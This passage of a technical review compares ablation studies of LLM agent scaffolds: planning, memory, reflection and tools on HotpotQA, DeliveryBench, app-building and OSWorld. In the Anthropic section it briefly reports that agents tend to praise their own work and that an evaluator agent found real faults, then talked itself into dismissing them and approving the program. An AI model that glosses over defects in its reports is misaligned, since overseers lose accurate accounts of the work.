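The agent had at most four steps per question and answered 100 questions in each run. Over ten runs, the agent with tools alone averaged 0.233 and the agent with all five components averaged 0.177. The agent with tools alone did better in eight of the ten runs, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). Liu also calculated Shapley values for HotpotQA and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems.

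| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Liu ran the full set of 32 combinations only once, and the Shapley values come from that run. The agent with only tools happened to score 0.284 in that run, well above its ten-run average, so adding anything to it looks worse than it should. The combinations that Liu ran ten times are a better guide. The table shows how much adding a component changed the average score.

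| Component added | To tools | To tools and structured reasoning | To tools, structured reasoning and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −0.011 | −0.034 | – |
| Memory | −0.006 | not given | 0.000 |
| Reflection | −0.040 | +0.005 | −0.011 |

Planning lowered the score in both cases, and also lowered it from 0.220 to 0.170 when the agent already had tools, structured reasoning and reflection. Memory made almost no difference, although Liu describes it as harmful. Reflection lowered the score of an agent that had only tools, but structured reasoning seems to have removed most of this effect.

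Liu also fitted an equation in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It explains 91.6% of the variation between the 32 scores, and Liu concludes that developers can assess components independently. But the presence or absence of tools alone accounts for about 86%, so the good fit is weak evidence about the other four components.

Even the value of tools is hard to interpret. The GSM8K column adds up to 0.240, the full agent's score, so the agent without any components must have scored zero. Yet a model of this size can solve many school mathematics problems when simply asked. The agent probably scored zero because removing the tools block also removed the command for submitting an answer, a problem that Liu acknowledges.

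The best combination for GSM8K was tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which solved 43% of the problems. All five components solved 24%, and tools alone solved 22%. In Liu's results, adding reflection to tools raised the score to 33%, so a developer who added components one at a time would have kept reflection and could then have found the best combination by adding structured reasoning. This contradicts Liu's claim that such a developer would have stopped at tools because every single addition lowered the score.

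Larger models gave different results on HotpotQA. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, while using all five components gave 0.372. Each figure comes from one run, and the gap between the best combination and the full set could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Liu tried eight combinations with Claude Haiku 4.5, and their scores ranged only from 0.395 to 0.398. Tools alone scored 0.396, and all five components scored 0.398.

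To test whether longer prompts explain the harm, Liu also replaced components with meaningless text of the same length. The agent with two real components scored 0.198, and the agent with padding instead scored 0.031. This doesn't settle the question, because the padded agent scored about as badly as the agent with no components and so apparently had no tools. A better test would add the padding to an agent with tools.

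All this evidence concerns instructions in a prompt. The memory component stored nothing outside the context, and an agent has little to forget in a run of four steps. Liu notes that planning and memory may behave differently in longer tasks.

### Different memories for a delivery courier

In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from components with fixed input and output formats, so that they could swap one without rewriting the others. Their main test was DeliveryBench, in which the agent works as a food courier in a simulated city. It must choose orders, keep its electric scooter charged, pack hot and cold food separately and meet deadlines. Its score is its profit in dollars per simulated hour. A run often takes more than a hundred steps.

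The simplest memory was a rolling buffer that pasted recent steps into the prompt. MemoryBank, which was more structured, stored past steps, summaries and general lessons, and retrieved those that resembled the current situation. With GPT-5 mini, replacing the buffer with MemoryBank raised a ReAct agent's hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67, averaged over three runs. The same change raised the hourly profit of a Plan-and-Solve agent, which wrote a plan and then followed it, from 6.18 to 26.78.

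These gains are large, but they come from changing the form of the memory. The buffer is also a memory, so this experiment, unlike Liu's, doesn't show how an agent would perform without one.

Two of the recorded runs suggest why the form of the memory matters. In one, the buffer repeated the full instructions and the map for every remembered step. The Plan-and-Solve agent had four minutes left to deliver an order. It calculated that the ride to the restaurant would take 3.7 minutes and set off, overlooking the further 3.9-minute ride to the customer. In the other, the memory contained short summaries. The agent had 16 minutes left and a nearly empty battery, and it worked out that it could arrive in time by charging for 7.7 minutes and riding for 4.0. The situations differed, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that planning methods gain much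 more from summarised lessons than from raw records.

MemoryBank did not work well with every model. The next table gives hourly profits for other models in the same ReAct agent, including versions that kept the buffer and added Self-Refine or Reflexion. The Qwen models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters ran with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Buffer | MemoryBank | Buffer and Self-Refine | Buffer and Reflexion |
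|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.39 | 44.47 | 32.74 | 40.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.53 | 22.75 | 15.87 | 32.93 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 26.97 | 26.69 | 26.44 | 33.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.57 | 34.70 | 25.05 | 27.41 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.64 | 7.49 | 18.36 | 14.69 |

MemoryBank-style memory considerably lowered profits for Gemini 3 Flash and the smallest Qwen model in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues call it the safest default. Their detailed results for GPT-5 mini can't confirm the rise to 30.67 because the profits listed are identical to those of Qwen3.5-9B, apparently due to a copying error.

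In these experiments, reflection brought large gains to weak pairings of reasoning and memory and smaller gains to strong ones. Reflexion raised the profit of all five models in the table. Self-Refine, which criticises each action before the agent takes it, halved Gemini's profit. It raised GPT-5's by only 8%, while the cost of the model calls increased from $12.99 to $22.94.

Reflection helped in one run with Self-Refine. The agent had collected two orders but kept sending invalid commands for packing them. After another failure, the criticism included advice to look inside the bag before trying again. The agent did so, packed one order at a time and succeeded. As in the earlier research on self-correction, the criticism was based on an actual error message.

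Training can also create a mismatch. Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on DeliveryBench in two ways. One used group relative policy optimisation with the ordinary history. The other, SUPO, had the model summarise its history every eight actions and continue from the summary. They then placed each trained model in agents with different memories, including DynamicCheatsheet, which keeps rewriting a short list of lessons.

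| Memory in a ReAct agent | Untrained | Trained on ordinary history | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |

MemoryBank helped the untrained model but lowered the profit of the model trained on ordinary history. Both structured memories helped the model trained with summaries. The differences are only a few dollars, but they are consistent with the evidence that some models depend on seeing the same kind of context they saw in training.

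Chen and colleagues also tested household tasks and navigation. Each set had only seven to ten tasks, too few to show reliably which components work best for each kind of task.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

Developers of commercial agents also remove components as their models improve. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, describes doing this at Anthropic with a scaffold that builds complete applications from a request of one to four sentences. It had three agents, which communicated through files:

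- **The planner** expanded the request into a product specification. It left out technical details, because a mistake in them could spread through all the later work.
- **The generator** wrote the program in sprints, each covering one feature.
- **The evaluator** opened the running program in a browser, used it as a person would, and graded each sprint. If any grade fell below a threshold, the generator had to fix the problems.

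Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one sprint of a game-making program, they listed 27 criteria.

Rajasekaran used the separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work. At first, the evaluator was also too lenient. It found real faults, then generated reasons to dismiss them and approved the program. Rajasekaran repeatedly read its logs and changed its prompt until its judgements were reasonable, and found this much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

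In the first comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent scaffold produced a game that worked, though it was unpolished. Its run took about six hours and cost about $200, according to Prabaker and Wilson. Anthropic reports that this was more than 20 times the cost of the single agent, so the single agent must have cost less than $10. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent a similar budget, for example to make several attempts or to test its own work in a browser.

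Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold. A radical cut made the results worse without revealing which parts had mattered, so the next attempt removed one component at a time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and the components fared as follows:

| Component | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Context resets | Already unnecessary with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | Removed with Opus 4.6, which built coherently for over two hours without them |
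| Planner | Kept, because without it the generator started building at once and produced fewer features |
| Evaluator | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

The evaluator became a waste of money on work that Opus 4.6 already did reliably, but it still helped with work at the limit of the model's ability. In a test of the simplified scaffold, the agents built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the recording button did not record. It could not judge the music, because Claude cannot hear. Because this was a different program, the lower cost does not measure how much the simplified scaffold saved.

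This is an engineering account by the model's developer, based on a few runs and largely on one person's judgement of the results. The model and the scaffold also changed together. Opus 4.6 managed without sprints, but Rajasekaran does not report a run of Opus 4.5 without them in the same scaffold, so sprints may never have been necessary. A factorial experiment could answer this, but at $200 a run, testing 32 combinations once each on one program would cost $6,400, and testing each ten times would cost $64,000.

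### Ablations with Claude Opus 5

The openJiuwen team at Huawei reports a more systematic ablation with a frontier model in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026). The team built a scaffold for operating desktop programs and tested it with Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a set of 361 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. The agent scored 93.5%, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model. Some of the lead may come from the about two dozen working rules in the system prompt, most of them written in response to observed failures.

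The team removed three groups of components, one group at a time:

- **State and context management** tells the model how many actions it has left, which windows may contain unsaved work and when it is repeating itself. It also repeats a briefing on the task at the end of the context before every call.
- **Probing** inspects the computer before the agent acts, loads relevant instructions about the software, and checks whether the task is possible.
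- **Verification** reports whether each action was carried out and returns a new picture of the window.

| Group removed | Tasks used for the comparison | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| State and context management, latest screenshot kept | 93 with several programs | 6.6 |
| State and context management, all screenshots kept | 93 with several programs | 5.5 |
| Probing | 50 | 6.0 |
| Verification | 49 | 4.1 |

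These losses are consistent with a strong model still benefiting from its scaffold in long tasks, but they are weak evidence for any one component. Each version ran only once. For probing and verification, the full agent had solved every task in the comparison, so even a rerun with nothing removed could only match that result or do worse. The two tasks lost without verification failed for reasons other than a missing check. The state management experiment changed both the reminders and the number of screenshots kept. The team did not test an agent that kept the last three screenshots, as the full agent does, but lacked the reminders.

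Without probing, the agent still recognised all 14 impossible tasks. It lost three possible tasks, two of them because it lacked a convention stated in the preloaded instructions. In one, "the current directory" meant the directory of the open terminal, but the agent used the home directory. On these tasks, the preparation helped by supplying knowledge about the software that Opus 5 could not have worked out by planning better.

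### Why the studies disagree

These experiments cover tasks of very different lengths. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, notes that the number of steps in a task, the size of the context window and the persistence of information can vary independently. In Liu's four-step runs, the context still held everything the agent had found, so an instruction to remember it could add little. A courier, by contrast, has to apply what it learned from one delivery to the next, and a poorly kept record of a hundred steps can crowd out the facts it needs.

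*HyMem* (2026) also reports a large benefit from memory in long tasks. Removing its memory management lowered the success rate from 63.0% to 54.0% on the research questions in BrowseComp-Plus and from 32.0% to 13.4% on the general tasks in GAIA. But longer tasks do not always need more memory. In *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026), a system for long household tasks had a success rate 2.7 points higher without its memory of past events, though it moved around much more. Removing the system's planner lowered the success rate by 3.8 points, and removing its critic lowered it by 8.5.

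Model strength also explains some of the disagreement. Opus 4.6 did not need its work divided into sprints, and reflection hurt the smaller Llama but helped the larger one. The flat results for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit this pattern, although the four-step limit may have held back every version of that agent equally. Strength does not explain all of the disagreement, however. Gemini 3 Flash earned slightly more than GPT-5 with the simple buffer, yet MemoryBank lowered Gemini's profit and raised GPT-5's.

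The studies also use the same words for different components:

| Study | Planning | Memory | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | An instruction to consider what is missing | An instruction to track facts | An instruction to ask whether the last step helped |
| Chen and colleagues | A plan written before acting | Stored records, summaries and lessons | Criticism of an action or a failed attempt |
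| Rajasekaran | A product specification | Files shared by the agents | A separate agent that uses the program |
| *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* | An inspection before starting | Reminders, a briefing and recent screenshots | A report and a picture after each action |

An evaluator that presses a recording button can discover that the button does nothing. It is unsurprising that this is more useful than an instruction to ask whether a step helped, which adds no information from outside the model. Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, similarly found that added components helped GPT-5.4 mini when their intermediate checks matched the benchmark's final acceptance criteria.

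The boundary between memory and planning is also unclear. HyMem's memory includes milestones and current goals, so removing it also removes much of the plan. In *Aligning Progress and Feasibility* (2026), retrieving complete records of past successes on ALFWorld did worse than having no memory. Adding an outline of a task's stages raised success to 92% and cut average steps from 21.6 to 16.4. The paper calls the component that tracks these stages "progress memory", but another researcher might reasonably call it a planner.

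The results on planning are therefore less contradictory than they look. In a short task, Liu's instruction concerned the next search, which the model had to choose anyway. Anthropic's planner determined how large a program to build, which a one-sentence request leaves open. An agent may need help deciding the size of a program even if it chooses its next search well on its own.
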